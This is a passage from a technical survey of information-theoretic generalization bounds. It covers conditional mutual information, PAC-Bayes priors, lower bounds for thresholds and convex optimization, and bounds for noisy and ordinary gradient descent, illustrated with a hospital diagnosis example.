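A finite CMI is thus no guarantee of a useful bound. For the exact average of continuous readings, each of the 2^n possible training sets gives a different average, so the output reveals every coin. CMI is then n ln 2 and the bound is 1.18 for every n. The remedy is again to take one pair at a time, as in a bound that Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, credit to Zhou, Tian and Liu:

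E[gen(W, S)] ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √( 2 I(W;U_i | Z_{i,0}, Z_{i,1}) ).

For 100 Gaussian readings, the information about each coin is about 0.0025 nats, half the per-example mutual information. The bound is still larger, 0.071 instead of 0.050, because it has a larger constant.

CMI suits algorithms that depend weakly on each record but may reveal a few of them exactly. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that if replacing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most ε, then CMI is at most εn, while I(W;S) may be infinite. For ε = 0.001, the average gap is at most 0.045. But CMI, like ordinary mutual information, is an average, so it constrains rare failures only weakly. An algorithm that memorizes its data with probability p and otherwise returns a fixed rule has a CMI of order pn, so no bound based on CMI alone can guarantee a failure probability below about CMI/n.

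### Classes of finite VC dimension

Once the 2n records are known, many algorithms have only a few possible outputs, and CMI is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Suppose an algorithm's output depends on only k of its training records, as when a threshold is set halfway between the highest healthy reading and the lowest sick one (k = 2). There are at most (2n)^k ways to choose k records in order from the doubled sample, so CMI is at most k ln(2n). With 1,000 patients, CMI for the threshold is at most 15.2 nats, and the bound is 0.17.

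The same idea brings in VC dimension. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2en/d)^d ways, far fewer than 2^(2n) when n is large. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that every such class has an empirical risk minimizer with

CMI ≤ d ln n + 2.

For straight-line rules on two markers (d = 3) and 1,000 patients, this gives 22.7 nats and a bound of 0.21. With 10,000 patients, the bound falls to 0.077. Apart from constants, the bound exceeds the classical VC rate of √(d/n) only by a factor of √(ln n). Steinke and Zakynthinou conjecture that a suitable approximate minimizer would remove the logarithm. They remove it for threshold rules when some threshold makes no errors, by showing that one minimizer's CMI then stays constant as n grows.

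If the algorithm makes few training errors, another of their inequalities is much stronger:

E[L(W)] ≤ 2 E[L_S(W)] + 3 CMI / n.

With no training errors, the bound for straight-line rules falls from 0.21 to 0.068 for 1,000 patients, and from 0.077 to 0.009 for 10,000.

The VC result holds only for empirical risk minimizers with a consistency property. If the recorded labels are replaced with the chosen rule's predictions, the algorithm must choose the same rule again, even after more records that agree with the rule are added. Without this property, an algorithm can hide information in its output. For example, when many thresholds fit the records equally well, it could choose one whose distant decimal places encode the whole training set. Its CMI would be n ln 2, or 693 nats for 1,000 patients, although the extra digits make no difference to the diagnoses.

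### Predictions, losses and loss differences

The gap depends on W only through its losses on the 2n records, so the proof still works with another quantity in place of W if that quantity determines those losses. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* uses the predictions on the doubled sample. A threshold can split 2,000 readings in at most 2,001 ways, so its predictions carry at most 7.6 nats about the coins, whatever its decimal places encode, and the bound falls from 1.18 to 0.12. For a general class of VC dimension d, the limit is d ln(2en/d) nats, which is 22.5 for straight-line rules and 1,000 patients. This gives the VC rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for every algorithm that chooses from the class.

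Once the records are known, the predictions determine the losses, and the losses in a pair determine their difference. Each step processes the output further, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the information about the coins.

When an algorithm makes no training errors and the loss is 0 or 1, the information in the loss difference gives the average population loss, L, exactly. If the rule is also right about the ghost patient in a pair, the difference is 0 and gives no information about the coin. If the rule is wrong about the ghost patient, which happens with probability L, the difference determines the coin. The difference therefore carries an average of L ln 2 nats per pair, and dividing by ln 2 gives L. The square-root bound is much looser here. At a population loss of 5%, the information is 0.035 nats per pair, and the square-root bound is 0.26.

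Lu and colleagues prove an exact formula that also covers algorithms with training errors, provided that the order of the records makes no difference to the algorithm. Take one patient from the doubled sample. Let T record whether that patient was in the training set, and let Λ be the rule's loss on the patient, again 0 or 1. Write a for the average training loss, b for the average population loss, and h(p) for the entropy of a coin with probability p. Then

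I(Λ;T) = h( (a + b)/2 ) − ½ h(a) − ½ h(b).

If a is 10% and b is 14%, then I(Λ;T) is 0.0019 nats. Given a and I(Λ;T), and knowing that b is at least a, we can solve for b and get exactly 14%, while the corresponding square-root bound gives 16.2%. But estimating I(Λ;T) requires losses on patients outside the training set, which give the population loss directly. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing bounds than for certifying a rule.

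A bound based on the rule's losses is less general than one based on the rule itself, because it covers only the loss in question. A small I(W;U|Z̃) limits the average gap for every loss in [0, 1] and for anything later computed from W without using the data again.

### Priors that see both samples, and faster rates

Grünwald and colleagues let the PAC-Bayes prior depend on all 2n records, but not on which member of each pair the algorithm trained on. By the earlier decomposition of relative entropy, the best such prior for a fixed doubled sample is the average of the output distributions over the 2^n possible results of the coin tosses. With this prior, the average relative entropy equals CMI, just as it equals I(W;S) with the best fixed prior.

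These priors also keep the relative entropy finite for deterministic algorithms with continuous parameters. Such an algorithm has at most 2^n outputs for a given doubled sample, so with a uniform prior over those outputs, the relative entropy is at most n ln 2. The hospital has no ghost records, but it can still use a bound that holds for all possible ghost records, such as d ln(2n) for a consistent minimizer over a class of VC dimension d.

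The paper's second contribution concerns how fast the bound shrinks. Let w* be the best available hypothesis. A Bernstein condition with exponent β between 0 and 1 requires a constant B such that, for every hypothesis w,

E[ ( ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(w*, Z) )² ] ≤ B ( L(w) − L(w*) )^β.

Near-best hypotheses then have losses similar to those of w*, so chance has less room to make a worse rule look better. The bound on the average gap becomes

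E[gen(W, S)] ≤ min(1, 2β) E[ L_S(W) − L_S(w*) ] + O( (CMI/n)^{1/(2−β)} ).

For empirical risk minimization, the first term is never positive. The result holds up to factors of ln ln n, provided, roughly, that the relative entropy grows more slowly than n.

For losses in [0, 1], the condition always holds with β = 0, which gives the usual square-root bound. With β = 1, the bound is of order CMI/n. If CMI stays constant, ten times as many patients then make the bound ten times smaller, rather than about three times smaller. Bounded squared error and bounded logistic loss satisfy the condition with β = 1. So does the 0-or-1 loss if some available rule never errs, because the squared loss difference then equals the loss.

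The condition can also hold when errors are unavoidable. Suppose w* gives every patient's true diagnosis, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random. If w disagrees with w* about a fraction r of patients, the left-hand side of the condition is r. The excess loss is 0.9r − 0.1r = 0.8r, so the condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1.25. As the label noise approaches 50%, B grows without limit.

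The faster rate applies to the average gap. The gap of even a fixed rule on a particular training set fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n, so the high-probability version keeps a term of that order. A Bernstein condition also doesn't help if CMI grows in proportion to n, as it does for the exact average of continuous readings, where CMI/n is always ln 2. The hospital usually doesn't know β for the 0-or-1 loss, and unless it uses empirical risk minimization, it can't evaluate the first term without knowing w*.

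### Changing the number of ghost records

Lu and colleagues connect most of these bounds by allowing any number of ghost records. They draw n + m records, divide them into k equal blocks, and leave out m/k records at random from each block. Their bound depends on how much information the output gives about which records were left out. With m = n and k = n, each block is a pair. As m grows, the training records become harder to pick out, and for a finite set of hypotheses this information approaches ordinary mutual information.

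In their first test case, each record is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. W is the average of the records, and the loss is squared error. The true gap is 2p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.0048 for p = 0.4 and n = 100 records. The table gives approximate values of four existing bounds for this case.

| Bound | Records left out (m) | Blocks (k) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example mutual information | unlimited | n | 0.050 |
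| One coin per pair | n | n | 0.071 |
| Mutual information | unlimited | 1 | 0.123 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

The leave-one-out bound is easier to compute, because it involves only n + 1 possible training sets instead of 2^n. But here it doesn't approach zero as n grows, because anyone who knows all n + 1 records and the average of n of them can work out whether the missing record is a 0 or a 1.

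In simulations with m between 100 and 10,000, increasing m lowered the one-block bound towards the mutual-information bound and the n-block bound towards the per-example bound. The flexibility thus repairs the leave-one-out bound, but in this case it does not improve on the best existing bound. It does improve on the best existing bound in two Gaussian examples. In the first, the algorithm averages Gaussian readings, with one reading left out of every block of three, and the new bound was lower than both the per-example and the pair-by-pair bounds. In the second, the algorithm decides only whether the mean is +1 or −1, and the new bound with two blocks was the only CMI bound in the comparison that was lower than the per-example bound.

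A second change lets the observer see only one record instead of its whole block. Because the records and the choice of training set are independent, seeing fewer records cannot increase the information. In the 0-or-1 example, even the leave-one-out bound then approaches zero. For p = 0.25 and 100 records, the single-record bounds are about 0.043, compared with 0.050 for the per-example bound. The true gap is 0.00375, so the change removes only a small part of the excess.

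### Other divergences

Relative entropy averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it gives little weight to rare outcomes with very large ratios. This helps bounds on the average gap but weakens bounds on the probability of a large gap. Two stricter measures are the χ²-divergence and maximal leakage. The χ²-divergence is the average of (dP/dQ − 1)² under Q. For a finite set of hypotheses, maximal leakage is the logarithm of Σ_w max_s P_{W|S}(w|s).

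The deterministic algorithm described earlier chooses among 1,000 rules but picks the same one for 99% of training sets. With 1,000 patients, a rule chosen independently of the data has a gap above 0.1, in either direction, with probability at most q = 2e^{−20}, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the algorithm picks the other 999 rules equally often in the remaining 1% of cases, the three measures give the following limits for the rule it actually chooses.

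| Measure | Value | Limit on the probability of a gap above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.125 nats | 0.9% |
| χ²-divergence | 999 | 0.2% |
| Maximal leakage | 6.9 nats | 0.0004% |

The leakage limit is 1,000q, which is the union bound. Mutual information gives the weakest limit here but by far the best bound on the average gap, 0.008.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive such limits for many divergences from the data-processing inequality, by keeping only whether the gap is large. For relative entropy and the χ²-divergence, they recover the best known inequalities without improving them. The improvements are for other measures, such as the Hellinger distance and reversed relative entropy. They also add a new inequality. For any event E and any γ,

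P(E) ≤ γ Q(E) + E_Q[ max(dP/dQ − γ, 0) ].

The last term of an older inequality is P(dP/dQ > γ), which depends on how often the ratio exceeds γ but not on the size of the excess. In the coin example, where the output matches its training flip 90% of the time, take γ = 1.5. The new inequality bounds the probability of a match by 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90, which is exact, while the older one gives 1.65. The new inequality also gives a bound for algorithms that satisfy approximate differential privacy, a common relaxation that allows a small probability of larger leaks. Maximal leakage can be infinite for these algorithms.

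Their numerical comparison uses data with two possible values, one of which has probability 0.001, and an algorithm that adds Gaussian or Laplace noise. They report that the χ² bound is tighter than the leakage bound for both kinds of noise. With their Gaussian settings and q = 5%, the χ² limit is 5.4% and the leakage limit is 6.0%. But the leakage bound becomes tighter once q falls below about 0.7%, so the better measure depends on how much confidence the hospital needs.

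Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, return to the average gap with an adjustable measure. For α ≥ 1, define

V_α = E_{w∼P_W}[ ( E_S | P_{W|S}(w|S)/P_W(w) − 1 |^α )^{1/α} ].

Hölder's inequality bounds the average gap by V_α times the largest value, over all w, of (E_S|gen(w, S)|^q)^{1/q}, where 1/α + 1/q = 1. When α = 1, V_α is twice the total variation, but the other factor is the worst possible gap, which need not shrink with n. When α = 2, the other factor is the largest standard deviation of the training loss over all w, which is at most 1/(2√n) for losses in [0, 1]. In the coin example, V_2 is 0.8, so the bound is 0.4, which equals the true gap. The mutual information bound is 0.429.

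Values of α above 2 allow losses with infinite variance, such as treatment costs in which a few patients account for most of the total. At α = 3, the bound requires only that the 1.5th power of the loss's deviation from its mean have a finite average. If V_3 stays constant, the bound shrinks only like n^{−1/3}, so halving it takes eight times as many patients instead of four.

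## Cases where learning succeeds but the information bounds fail

Low information guarantees a small average gap but is not necessary for one. The earlier threshold, which encodes the whole training set in its distant decimal places, gives practically the same diagnoses as a rounded one, so its gap is practically the same. But if each of 1,000 records contains 100 bits, the threshold carries about 69,000 nats of information about the training set, and the mutual-information bound on the gap is 5.9.

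Mutual information counts the extra digits because it does not depend on how the output is used. Any one-to-one relabelling of the outputs leaves it unchanged. In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) make the same criticism of the mutual information between a network's input and its internal representation. Relabelling the representation does not change this quantity, so it does not favour representations with simple decision boundaries. It can also be infinite for deterministic networks.

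The hospital can remove the digits by rounding, or it can measure the information in the predictions. The problem is more serious if every accurate algorithm for a task has to reveal a lot about its data, because then switching to another accurate algorithm does not help. Researchers have proved that this happens for two kinds of task that are easy to learn.

### Thresholds on a line

A blood marker takes one of N values, and an unknown threshold perfectly separates healthy from sick patients. Any algorithm that returns a threshold with no training errors needs fewer than 50 patients to get the error rate below 25% with 99% confidence, however large N is.

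Bassily and colleagues proved a lower bound on the information for algorithms that are proper, meaning they always return a threshold, and consistent, meaning they make no training errors when some threshold makes none. For every such algorithm, randomized or not, there is a distribution of patients for which I(W;S) is at least a constant times ln ln N / n².

The proof for deterministic algorithms takes N = 2^k and uses training sets with n − 2 healthy patients at the lowest reading, one healthy patient at reading i and one sick patient at a higher reading j. The returned threshold has to lie between i and j. A table lists this threshold in row i and column j, and is mirrored across its diagonal. Some row of the table contains at least k + 1 different thresholds, by induction on k. By the induction hypothesis, the lower half of the readings has a row with k different thresholds, all of them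 low, and the upper half has a column with k different thresholds, all of them high. If the entry where this row and column cross is low, it is new to the column, and if it is high, it is new to the row, so one of them has k + 1 different thresholds.

At least about k/2 of these thresholds lie on one side of the diagonal. Suppose they are in row r. The hard distribution puts most patients at the lowest reading and a few at r, and spreads a few more evenly over the readings j that produce the different thresholds. A training set has the special form with probability of order 1/n². When it does, the output reveals which j occurred, which provides ln(k/2) nats of information.

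This lower limit on the mutual information grows extremely slowly with N, the number of possible readings. For 64-bit readings and n = 1,000 patients, it is a few millionths of a nat. There are only about 2⁶⁴ thresholds, so the mutual information is at most 44 nats and the bound on the generalization gap is 0.15. For the lower limit to make the mutual-information bound vacuous, ln ln N would have to be of order n³.

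Bassily and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could avoid the limit by making a few training errors or by returning something other than a threshold. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, showed that it cannot. Take any algorithm, any n and any number K. If the marker can take every whole number as a value, there is a distribution of patients, perfectly separable by a threshold, such that for every prior π, with probability at least 1/16 over the training set,

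D(ρ‖π) > K  or  L(ρ) > 1/4.

The prior π may even depend on the distribution of patients, so we can choose π = P_W. If the algorithm's error rate is at most 25% with probability 0.99, then the relative entropy to P_W exceeds K on at least 1/16 − 1/100, or about 5%, of training sets. I(W;S) is therefore above 0.05K, and K can be arbitrarily large.

In an earlier example, the posterior was uniform between the highest healthy reading and the lowest sick one, and its relative entropy was only 6.9 nats. The same algorithm can have a much larger relative entropy if the possible readings are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to 10^M, all equally common, with the true threshold in the middle of the list. If the highest healthy reading is 10^i and the lowest sick one is 10^j, the posterior puts at least 90% of its probability between 10^(j−1) and 10^j. The lowest sick reading varies over roughly M/n values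 from one training set to the next, and no prior can give high probability to all the corresponding intervals, so the typical relative entropy grows like ln M.

For an arbitrary algorithm, Livni and Moran find such readings with Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that proves that large structures contain regular parts. A large enough domain contains a large subset of readings on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the readings' order rather than their values. The patients' readings come from this subset, again with the true threshold in the middle. An accurate algorithm's probability of predicting "sick" has to rise from near 0 to near 1 across the subset, and it can change noticeably only at the n training readings, so at one of them it jumps by at least a constant divided by n. Anyone who draws enough hypotheses from the posterior can find this jump by binary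 search and so recover one patient's reading. A fixed prior gives most of the possible locations almost no probability, so by the data-processing inequality, the relative entropy between the posterior and the prior must be large.

The hard distribution has to depend on the algorithm. If the hospital knew how the marker was distributed, it could place 40 thresholds so that one of them errs on at most 1.25% of patients. With a uniform prior over these thresholds, the relative entropy of choosing one is ln 40 ≈ 3.7 nats for any N. If the chosen threshold errs on 1.25% of 1,000 records, the kl bound with δ = 0.05 is 3.6%. Letting only the prior depend on the distribution is not enough, because the algorithm's outputs would still vary too much.

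Livni and Moran call the weak dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The theorem requires N to be so large that taking its logarithm n times in a row still gives a large number. Even 2^65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits, is reduced to 1 by taking the binary logarithm five times. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful PAC-Bayes bounds for readings stored on a real computer. It does prove that PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior cannot explain why the number of patients needed is independent of N.

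The bounds fail when they use unconditional quantities, and conditioning on the doubled sample removes the failure. For a threshold halfway between the two nearest training readings, the conditional mutual information (CMI) is at most 15.2 nats with 1,000 patients, whatever N is. Grünwald and colleagues extend this result to other classes of finite VC dimension by using priors that depend on the doubled sample.

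### Convex problems in high dimension

Even with conditioning, the bounds fail in stochastic convex optimization, a standard model for studying gradient-based training. A hypothesis is a vector w of d numbers with length at most R. For every record z, the loss is a convex function of w, and moving w by a distance t changes the loss by at most Gt. The aim is a small excess risk, which is the population loss minus the lowest population loss of any allowed hypothesis. The best guarantee that holds for all such problems is of order GR/√n, whatever the dimension. It improves to order 1/n for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic in every direction.

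Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, uses a very simple example. Records are vectors with entries ±1/√d, so they have length 1. Hypotheses have length at most 1, and the loss is ‖w − z‖². The best hypothesis is the mean record μ. The average Z̄ of the training records has an expected excess risk of at most 1/n. For any hypothesis w, whatever its relation to the data, the gap is

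L(w) − L_S(w) = 2w·(Z̄ − μ) ≤ 2‖Z̄ − μ‖,

and the right-hand side averages at most 2/√n. Every algorithm therefore has a small average gap in every dimension, and the proof needs no information theory.

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies gradient descent in the general convex setting. The algorithm repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss, and if w leaves the permitted ball, moves it back to the nearest point in the ball. With suitable step sizes and on the order of n² steps or more, it achieves the optimal rate GR/√n. The proof uses the algorithm's stability, meaning that replacing one record changes the losses of the output very little.

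Haghifam and colleagues derived bounds of order GR√(I/n) for these problems, where I is either I(W;S) or CMI, and proved that they are tight up to a constant. They also constructed a problem in which both quantities are too large for the bounds to give the optimal rate. The per-example versions also fail on this problem, as does a version of CMI that uses only the losses on the doubled sample. McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound and the conditional one of Grünwald and colleagues are vacuous on it. Since the bounds are tight for some problems of this kind, they fail here because the information terms are too large, not because a step in the proof is loose.

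Livni showed that the failure of mutual information extends to all algorithms. For every algorithm that achieves an excess risk of ε < 1/54 with n records, there is a distribution for which I(W;S) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. The same lower bound holds for the sum of the per-example terms I(W;Z_i). In the quadratic example, the optimal rate is ε = 1/n, so the lower bound becomes d/n nats and the mutual-information bound on the error is at least of order √d/n. Ignoring constants, the mutual-information bound is vacuous with 1,000 records and a million or more parameters, although the excess risk is about 0.001.

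A large I(W;S) can still come from a single record, because one exact record can contain d bits. Each record adds at most ln 2 nats to CMI, so CMI comes closer to counting how many records the output reveals. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this number must also be large. Their theorems cover every algorithm that achieves an excess risk of ε with high probability, when d is at least of order n² ln n. For each algorithm, there is a distribution for which the information is at least the amount in the table, which leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

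| Result | Type of loss | Best possible excess risk | Information forced at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livni | Convex | 1/√n | I(W;S) ≥ d/n^(7/2) |
| Livni | Quadratic | 1/n | I(W;S) ≥ d/n |
| Attias and colleagues | Convex | 1/√n | CMI ≥ 1/ε² = n |
| Attias and colleagues | Strongly convex | 1/n | CMI ≥ 1/ε = n |

When CMI is of order n, the bound stays at a constant multiple of GR however many records there are. The per-pair version has the same lower limits. For convex losses, the CMI bound is at least of order 1/(ε√n), so it falls to ε only when n reaches about 1/ε⁴. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.05 this takes 160,000 records, while 400 are enough to learn.

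The CMI limits cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors, because an algorithm with far more data than it needs can train on a random subset of about 1/ε² records, and its CMI is then at most the size of the subset. The limits also rule out learning at the optimal rate from a small, fixed number of the training records, which is possible when learning thresholds.

In the quadratic example, an accurate output has to point in roughly the same direction as μ. The algorithm can estimate μ only from its records, so its output also points slightly towards each of them, and this reveals information about them. Suppose that μ is zero, n = 1,000 and d = 6.9 million, which is about n² ln n. Then Z̄·z is close to 0.001 for every training record z, but typically only about 0.00001 in size for a new one, so anyone who has Z̄ can distinguish training records from new ones.

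Attias and colleagues turn this into a game in which an adversary sees the output, one record and the data distribution, and guesses whether the record was in the training set. In their hard problems, the adversary identifies a constant fraction of the training records of any algorithm that learns at the optimal rate, and almost never mistakes a new record for a training record. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On Traceability in ℓ_p Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found a sharp threshold in excess risk when distances are measured in other ways. Below the threshold, every algorithm that uses its data efficiently must memorize a constant fraction of its training records, while above it some algorithms need not memorize any.

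### Adding noise or compressing the output

A common way to reduce the information is to analyse a noisy copy of the output. The original algorithm's generalization gap equals the noisy copy's gap plus a correction for the noise. Haghifam and colleagues show that this approach fails for gradient descent when the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions. Even if the analyst tunes the noise to the data distribution, either the information or the correction remains too large.

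In the quadratic example with μ = 0, n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, a mutual information of 5 nats requires noise whose squared length averages about 100. This noise raises the excess risk from 0.001 to about 100. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the zero vector has an excess risk of zero here and at most 1 for any other μ. Livni's theorem implies that no other kind of noise can help an algorithm that must be accurate on every distribution.

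The noise is so harmful because it hides all d coordinates at once, while the gap depends on the output through a single average. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) therefore projects W onto a few random directions that do not depend on the data, rounds the result, and maps it back to d dimensions. This replacement for W has to preserve only the average gap, up to a small error that is added to the bound. The information term is then the CMI of the rounded projection.

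In the quadratic example, one random direction is enough. Let g be a vector with d independent standard Gaussian entries, and let û be u = g·W rounded up or down to a whole number at random, so that its average remains u. Replacing W with ûg leaves the average gap unchanged. This is because the average of (g·w)(g·v) is w·v for any fixed vectors w and v, so (ûg)·(Z̄ − μ) has the same average as W·(Z̄ − μ). Because W has length at most 1, the variance of û is at most 1.25 on average, and a whole number with this variance has entropy below 1.6 nats. The resulting bound on the average gap is about 13/√n in every dimension, compared with 2/√n from the direct argument.

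Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain bounds of order 1/√n for the problems of Attias and colleagues and of Livni, where the earlier bounds do not shrink as n grows. They report that an earlier bound based on lossy compression gives order 1/n on the example of Haghifam and colleagues. For some non-convex problems, their own bound has order n^(−1/4). They conclude that the failures are not inherent to the CMI framework.

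This conclusion is compatible with the lower limits because the CMI of W itself remains large for every accurate algorithm, while the new bound measures a different variable. The repair also relies on ordinary concentration inequalities to show that the replacement has nearly the same gap as W. For the quadratic loss, such an inequality bounds the gap without any information term.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also show that for every algorithm there is another that does not memorize its data and has a comparable gap. They infer that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. This is true if good generalization means a small gap, which even an algorithm that ignores its data achieves. But Attias and colleagues proved their result for algorithms with a low population loss. In the example above, a single draw of ûg has length about √d|û| and is usually a very poor hypothesis, although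 its average gap is the same.

### Information in the loss differences

The smallest of the measures based on the doubled sample uses only the difference between the two losses in each pair. Processing the output can only reduce information, so the theorems on the CMI of W don't settle whether accuracy also forces this measure to be large. In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) proved that it does for a class of problems that includes logistic regression with a quadratic penalty on the weights.

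In these problems, the loss is a smooth convex function of w·z, with a nonzero slope at zero, plus a penalty on w. The records have independent entries ±1/√d, and d is at least 32n, or a larger multiple of n for some losses. If an algorithm's outputs have length at most 1 and it achieves the optimal excess risk ε on the whole family of distributions, then for some distribution in the family, its loss differences carry on the order of n bits of information. Bounds that multiply the square root of this information by the range of the loss therefore stay above a positive constant. Yet every algorithm with outputs of length at most 1 has an average gap of at most 4G/√n, where G is now a bound on the slope of the smooth function.

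With 1,000 records, 64,000 dimensions and μ = 0, the training mean's loss (half the squared distance) is about 0.001 lower on a record in the training set than on its partner. Two other terms add noise to this difference, but each is typically only 0.000125 in size. The sign of the difference therefore nearly always shows which record was in the training set, which is almost a full bit of information. Yet a difference of 0.001 hardly matters for a loss whose range is of order 1. With the 0-or-1 loss, by contrast, any nonzero difference is as large as possible.

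The constants in the theorem are small. For the training mean, the proof guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per pair, while Yueksel estimated about 0.9 in simulations with n from 50 to 3,000 and d = 64n. The bounds based on the range of the loss were at least 2.09 throughout, and 128 to 6,290 times the true gap.

The proof causes part of this failure because it multiplies the information by the range of the loss differences, although their typical size is only of order ε. Using their average square instead gives a bound of the right order. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the gap equally well by the root-mean-square loss difference, with no information term. In the simulations with the training mean, this bound was 12 to 13% above the true gap. Adding noise to the loss differences, with the noise as large as the range of the loss, also gives a bound of the right order, but it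 is no better than the one without information.

Adding noise to the loss differences also distinguishes algorithms with the same I(W;S). Multiplying the training mean by ‖Z̄‖^(−2/3) gives the best fit to the training data under a different penalty. The rescaling is one-to-one, so both algorithms have the same mutual information with their data. With 1,000 records and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the loss differences of the training mean carry at most 30 bits for any distribution in the family. The loss differences of the rescaled mean carry at least 125 bits when μ = 0.

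Yueksel's theorem applies only at the optimal sample size. The number of dimensions has to grow almost in proportion to n, because a rounded output with far fewer dimensions carries too little information. The theorem does not cover the projected and rounded outputs of Sefidgaran and colleagues, or bounds that scale the information by the algorithm's stability.

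## Computing the bounds for neural networks and language models

Most of the information measures in the earlier bounds are averages over training sets, but a trained network comes from just one. To get numbers for real networks, researchers replace these averages with quantities they can calculate. If training is noisy, they can bound how much each step reveals about the data. They can also fix a prior and directly compute the relative entropy between the trained network and that prior.

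### Estimating mutual information from samples

I(W;S) depends on how the output would vary across training sets, but one training run gives only one output for one training set. The same trained network could come from an algorithm that always returns it, with zero mutual information, or from one that returns a different network for every data set. Repeating the run on fresh data is practical only for small problems, such as the logistic regression that Bu and colleagues trained on 5,000 simulated data sets.

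Even many repetitions help little when the mutual information is large. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that if a method is valid for all distributions, the high-confidence lower bound it computes from N samples cannot exceed order ln N.

The birthday problem limits the lower bounds on mutual information that a method can give from samples. Suppose we draw 1,000 pairs from a continuous distribution, then replace that distribution with a list of 50 million pairs drawn from it, all equally likely. A sample of 1,000 pairs from the list contains a repeat with probability about 1%, and without a repeat it looks like a sample from the original distribution. But the mutual information under the list is at most ln(50 million) ≈ 17.7 nats. A method whose lower bounds are correct 99% of the time can therefore almost never give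 a bound above 17.7 nats from 1,000 pairs, even if the true value is infinite.

Generalization bounds require an upper limit on the mutual information between the training data and the algorithm's output, and samples alone cannot provide one. An algorithm might ignore its data except in one run out of a billion, when it outputs an exact copy of a training record with continuous values. Its mutual information is infinite, but 1,000 runs would almost certainly show no dependence. A useful upper limit has to come from knowledge of how the algorithm works.

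### Adding up the information in noisy steps

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) makes such a limit possible because it adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step. If g_t is the average gradient of the current batch, the step is

W_{t+1} = W_t − η g_t + √(2η/β) ε_t.

Here η is the step size, ε_t has independent standard Gaussian entries, and a larger β means less noise. In 2018, Pensia, Jog and Loh bounded the information in the final parameters by the information in the whole path, which the chain rule splits into steps:

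I(W_T;S) ≤ I(W_0, ..., W_T; S) = Σ_t I(W_{t+1}; S | W_0, ..., W_t).

The random starting point W_0 carries no information about the data. For each later step, imagine someone who knows the path so far but not the data, and who predicts the next position with a Gaussian of the same width as the noise. The average relative entropy to any such prediction is at least the mutual information. If the predicted gradient is off by a vector ξ_t, the centres of the two Gaussians are η‖ξ_t‖ apart, and the Gaussian formula gives

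η²‖ξ_t‖² / (2 · 2η/β) = βη‖ξ_t‖²/4 nats.

Negrea and colleagues print half this amount, so the bounds they derive from it need an extra factor of √2.

The simplest prediction is that the parameters do not change, which makes ξ_t the gradient. If no gradient is longer than G, T steps reveal at most βηTG²/4 nats of information about the training data. With β = 1,000, η = 0.001, G = 1 and 10,000 steps, that is 2,500 nats, and for 50,000 records the average gap is at most 0.16. With G = 10, the limit on the information is 100 times larger and the bound on the gap is 1.6, which is vacuous. Pensia and colleagues used a worst-case limit on the gradient's length, and Negrea and colleagues point out that this limit is enormous or infinite for deep networks.

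Their own predictor, which uses all the records but one, makes ξ_t far smaller. In their simulations, the resulting bound stayed non-vacuous for many more passes through the data than an earlier bound based on gradient norms. It was tightest when the step size and β were small, but they note that a low training error is then hard to reach with SGLD. In the example above, the noise added to a million-parameter network at each step has a length of about 1.4, while the gradient moves the parameters by at most 0.001.

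A drawback of following the whole path is that the sum can only grow as training continues, even if later steps erase information that earlier ones revealed. The result still limits only the average gap.

### Virtual noise for ordinary gradient descent

Most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without added noise, so the Gaussian formula does not apply directly. One solution is to add noise only in the proof. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, describes the construction. The real path W_t is unchanged, and next to it runs an imaginary path

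W̃_{t+1} = W̃_t − η g_t + ε_t,

where g_t is still the gradient at the real parameters W_t. The imaginary path ends at the trained network plus the accumulated noise.

The average gap of the trained network is then the gap of its noisy copy plus a correction for the noise. To limit the information in the copy, the proof uses an observer who sees only the noisy path and predicts each step with the population gradient at W̃_t. The observer makes two errors, because the batch gradient differs from the population gradient and the population gradient at W̃_t differs from the one at W_t. More noise makes the step harder to distinguish from the prediction, but it also increases the second error and the correction. As described earlier, Haghifam and colleagues found a convex problem in which no amount of equal noise in all directions gives a useful bound.

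Earlier versions fixed the amount of noise in advance. Partohaghighi lets the noise's size and shape depend on the past of the real path, for example by adding more noise in directions where the loss is flat. Because that past depends on the data, an observer who sees only the noisy path may not know which noise to expect. The bound therefore includes an extra relative entropy term between the actual noise and the observer's guess.

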